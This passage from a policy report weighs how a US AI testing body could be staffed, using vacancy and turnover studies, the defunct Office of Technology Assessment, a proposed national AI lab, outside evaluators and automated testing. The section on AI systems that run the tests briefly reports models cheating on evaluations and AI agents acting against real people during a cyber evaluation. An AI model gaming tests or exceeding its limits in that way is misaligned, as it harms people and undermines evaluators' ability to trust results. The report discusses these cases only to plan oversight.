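A young agency can also lack a permanent leader. *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance* (Richardson, Piper and Lewis, 2025) compares ratings of 125 agencies with the number of months each had gone without a Senate-confirmed leader since January 2017. The ratings came from senior federal officials, who were asked in 2020 to rate agencies they worked with.

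Agency ratings ranged from −1.96 to 1.41, and each year of vacancy was associated with a rating 0.14 to 0.17 points lower, about a fifth of the typical spread between agencies. Most of the decline came early in a vacancy, and the estimated effect leveled off after roughly three years. An earlier analysis by Piper and Lewis (2022) found a larger gap, of about one standard deviation for agencies with vacancies of three to four years. Richardson and colleagues estimated a gap of about two-thirds of a standard deviation for a vacancy of three and a half years.

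The likely explanation is that temporary leaders avoid projects they cannot finish. In 2021 the government's personnel office still processed federal retirement claims by hand in an old limestone mine. Replacing that system would have taken years, and an acting director with a few months in the job had little reason to start. An AI testing body faces similar choices about whether to take on multi-year computing contracts and new hiring systems.

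This is only a correlation. The researchers controlled for each agency's politics and earlier workforce skills, but a troubled agency may struggle to attract a leader. Only 9.1 percent of the officials they contacted completed the survey, and some respondents may have rated an agency lower because they knew it had no confirmed head.

If CISA followed the average pattern, its almost two years without a confirmed director would correspond to a rating about 0.3 points lower. The study applies less directly to the US center, because its director does not need Senate confirmation.

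### Departures after an election

Personnel records from 1988 to 2011, covering about 3.5 million civilian federal employees outside the Defense Department, show that about 7.7 percent of career senior executives left in an ordinary year. In the first year of a new administration, 9.3 percent left, or about 110 more people from a group of 7,000. These executives were also somewhat more likely to leave when their agency's mission clashed with the president's views.

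Employees in General Schedule grades 13 to 15, the grades of many experienced specialists, were instead slightly less likely to leave in a new president's first year, perhaps because their bosses' departures gave them a chance of promotion.

The analysis behind these figures is stronger than a survey because it used actual departures rather than stated plans and took account of each person's agency, occupation, age and length of service. But only four new administrations began in those years, so it cannot show how an unusual one would affect departures.

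Eleven agencies with health or safety missions lost 15 percent of their employees in 2025, compared with an average of 6.2 percent for all employees in the older records. The two groups of agencies differ, but the gap is too large to dismiss as ordinary turnover after an election. An AI testing body can expect to lose a few senior managers when a new president takes office, but it will lose many of its engineers only if the new administration sets out to shrink the workforce.

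### Agencies missing from the comparison

Most comparisons of agencies leave out the failures. In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 agencies (6 percent) had closed. His sample covered agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so it missed any that opened and closed between those years. Lewis corrected this by counting every agency that began after 1945 and appeared in the government manual, and he found a closure rate about nine times as high. Even his data exclude agencies that were proposed but never created.

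The FDA eventually got enough reviewers, which shows that an understaffed agency can recover late. Its history can't show how likely that is, because the older American agencies in this comparison all survived, and others may have started just as slowly and disappeared before anyone studied them.

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment is one of the missing cases. A 1972 law created it to advise members of both parties on science and technology. Because it belonged to Congress, it was exempt from White House budget review. By Lewis's estimates, its basis in statute and this exemption should both have helped it last. Congress stopped funding it in 1995, the year a new Republican majority took over, but left the 1972 law in force.

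By 1990 the office had been operating for more than 15 years, and a researcher choosing successful technical agencies that year might well have included it. It would be missing from a sample drawn from the agencies operating today. The Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service have taken over some of its work.

Members of Congress have tried several times to bring the office back. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) describes the latest bill, H.R. 10946. Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced it in late October with Jay Obernolte and three other members. The new Congressional Office of Technology would have to answer lawmakers' questions within two weeks and could borrow scientists and engineers from universities and companies for up to a year.

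The bill specifies no funding. The most recent request for a revived office was $6 million, which would pay for about 17 people at IFP's figure of $350,000 per technical employee. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January, it will lapse like the earlier attempts. A study of how agencies grow would not include the failed attempts, because none of them produced an agency.

### A national AI laboratory

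All of this evidence concerns government agencies and their employees. Some people think this is the wrong focus, because governments could pay others to test AI models.

The most developed American proposal is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. It calls on the Commerce Department to sponsor a federally funded research and development center, an organization that a university, nonprofit or company runs for the government under a long-term agreement. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages, is the best-known example. Staff at these centers are not civil servants, so the General Schedule's pay ceiling does not apply to them.

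The federation says a prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For a full laboratory, it points to the Software Engineering Institute, a defense research center with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

That is about $186,000 per person, which looks too low for AI research. The federation itself reports that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the federal pay ceiling, and senior researchers at least five times the ceiling. At five times the 2026 ceiling, ten senior researchers would cost almost $10 million a year, about as much as the US center's entire appropriation.

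The federation does not expect the laboratory to match those salaries. It notes that many senior researchers have sought university jobs at much lower pay for the freedom to choose and publish their work, and it hopes to attract them. That freedom would depend partly on the sponsor. In June 2026, the administration stopped the US center from publishing reports on leading models, and it could place similar restrictions on a laboratory it paid for.

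Setting up a laboratory would also take time. Commerce would have to publish at least three notices over 90 days, show that no existing organization could meet its needs, pass a White House review and choose an operator. When NIST set up a cybersecurity center of this kind, it published the first notice in April 2013 and awarded the contract 17 months later, in September 2014. If Commerce published its first notice in January 2027 and moved at the same speed, it would sign a contract in June 2028. The operator would then have to recruit researchers, so the laboratory would start testing no sooner than a new agency whose funding arrived after an average delay.

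The laboratory could solve the problem of federal pay and hiring rules, but it would also need money from Congress, so it would compete with the US center for the same limited budget.

### Paid outside evaluators

Companies and nonprofits that already test AI models can start sooner than agencies that must first hire staff. Scale AI's chemistry-risk test, for example, spared the US center from hiring a team of chemists. The EU's scientific panel serves a similar purpose.

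Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often get limited access and little time. A government contract does not change this if the developer can still refuse. The EU is in a stronger position because its law obliges developers to cooperate. But every additional organization with access is another place from which a model could leak.

Outside evaluators may also depend on the companies they evaluate. Scale AI, for example, sells data and services to AI developers. Licensed auditors under the draft Great American AI Act would also have reason to avoid offending their clients. The threat of losing a license could discourage lenient audits if the licensing body had staff who could recognize them.

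In the Partnership for Public Service's *Survey on the Future of Government Service* (2020), 61 percent of federal executives were satisfied with their contractors' performance, and 54 percent thought their agency integrated contractors and employees effectively. Only 45 percent thought their agency had enough employees to do a good job. These opinions are about government work in general, but they suggest that agencies that hire contractors still need staff to manage them.

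### AI systems that run the tests

AI systems already do some of the testing, such as grading answers to question sets. Automation lets a small team test more models and repeat tests whenever a company changes its model.

How much staff time this saves depends on which tasks it covers. Suppose an evaluation takes ten weeks of staff time, with four for designing the tests, three for running them and three for checking the results. If AI systems ran all the tests, the evaluation would still take seven weeks of staff time. Coding agents can also help build the tests, which would save more.

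Checking is the hardest part to hand over. The UK institute has relied on manual review to catch models that cheat, but this may not keep up as models improve.

If a model cheats in 2 percent of its runs, reviewers who read a random sample of 50 transcripts have about a 64 percent chance of seeing any cheating. For a 95 percent chance, they need to read about 150, and some transcripts run to hundreds of pages. An AI reviewer could read every transcript, but people would still need to check a sample of its judgments, particularly if it shared weaknesses with the model under test.

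Automated tests also need skilled engineers to contain them, as the UK institute learned when AI agents took action against real people during a cyber evaluation. Automation therefore reduces the need for people who run routine tests more than for people who design, supervise and interpret tests.

### The experts a government still needs

A government that buys evaluations has to decide which dangers matter and what access the testers need. It cannot leave those decisions entirely to a contractor, because some of the relevant information about hostile groups is secret. It then has to judge whether the work is sound. Officials also have to act on the results, which may mean pressing a company to fix a safeguard or defending an order in court.

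Under federal rules, an agency may sponsor a research center only if the government has enough expertise to evaluate that center's work objectively. The Federation of American Scientists expects the US center to provide this expertise for the national laboratory. A team of perhaps 20 to 35 people would then have to judge the work of several hundred while continuing its own tests. The laboratory would therefore make a stronger US center more necessary, and the federation also supports expanding the US center.

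Both weak and heavy oversight have caused problems. The federation reports concerns that agencies have renewed agreements with research centers without properly assessing the alternatives, and that some centers have drifted beyond their original missions. At the Energy Department, closer supervision led to complaints of micromanagement. The federation recommends that the sponsor set the goals, leave the methods to the laboratory and exchange staff with it often. These exchanges require the sponsor to have technical staff it can send.

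The rules set no minimum number of experts, but IFP's estimate gives a rough idea of how many the US center would need. About 70 of the 150 technical staff in IFP's fully equipped version of the center would develop tests and standards, and another 39 would monitor AI and run tests. If outside organizations and automation replaced everyone in the first group and half of the second, about 60 technical staff would remain. At $350,000 each, they would cost about $21 million a year, which is more than the center has had in any year so far. The government would also have to pay the outside organizations.
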